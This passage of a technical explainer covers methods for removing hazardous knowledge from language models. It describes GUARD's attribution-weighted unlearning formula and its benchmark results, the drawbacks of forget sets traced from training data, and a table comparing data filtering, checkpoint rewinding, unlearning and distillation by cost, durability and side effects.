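aᵢ = gᵢ · (average retain gradient)

wᵢ = n × exp(−aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−aⱼ/τ)

The weight wᵢ sets how strongly to unlearn document i, n is the number of forget documents, and τ controls how much the weights differ. A document with a high aᵢ supports knowledge the developer wants to keep, so it gets a low weight. If two documents have aᵢ scores of 1 and 0 and τ is 1, their weights are 0.54 and 1.46. A biography of Verlinden that also explains Belgian geography would get less weight than a note that gives only her birthplace.

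On TOFU, gradient ascent nearly destroyed the model's answers about retained authors, leaving their overlap with the correct answers at 0.18 out of 100. GUARD's weights raised this to 22.40, which is still low, but they also helped NPO. On a separate news benchmark, NPO with GUARD scored 50.0 on knowledge to be retained, compared with 43.1 for RMU. Both benchmarks supplied the forget set, so GUARD doesn't show that attribution can be used to choose one.

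A traced forget set might also do worse. Like a narrow filter, it covers only the facts in the probe. It may also include documents that don't state the fact, such as biographies of other people, and unlearning them could damage ordinary knowledge. If the aim is to remove the knowledge whatever its source, a varied set of statements written for the purpose may work better than four from the training data.

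No published study appears to have compared forget sets chosen by tracing with sets chosen by topic on WMDP-Bio and then run a relearning test. Until one does, a developer should start with a broad set chosen by topic and use the trace to add missing kinds of documents, such as biographies in Dutch.

### Choosing between the options

Filtering the data for the next training run has the best evidence for a model whose weights will become public. Rewinding is worth considering when the knowledge came from a distinct part of the data that the model saw late in training. Unlearning suits a model already in use if the developer controls its weights, and distillation makes the unlearning more durable if the developer has the compute for it.

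| Option | What the developer must know | Cost | Durability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the next run | How to recognise the topic; data order not needed | A full training run, plus less than 1% for the filter | The best measured so far | Weaker knowledge of neighbouring sciences |
| Rewind | Data order, checkpoints with optimiser states, and where the relevant documents lie | 90% of the run if the knowledge appears a tenth of the way through; 9% if it came from the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens | Untested for hazardous knowledge; depends on how much the earlier checkpoint holds and later text restores | Loses whatever else the removed documents taught |
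| Unlearn | A forget set and a retain set; sources not needed | A short fine-tuning run | Low; 60 examples undid most of it in one test | From slight to severe, depending on the method |
| Unlearn, then distil | The same, plus enough general text for distillation | 60% to 80% of retraining at the strongest setting | Close to filtering in small tests; less clear on WMDP | General knowledge score 4.88% lower in the WMDP test |
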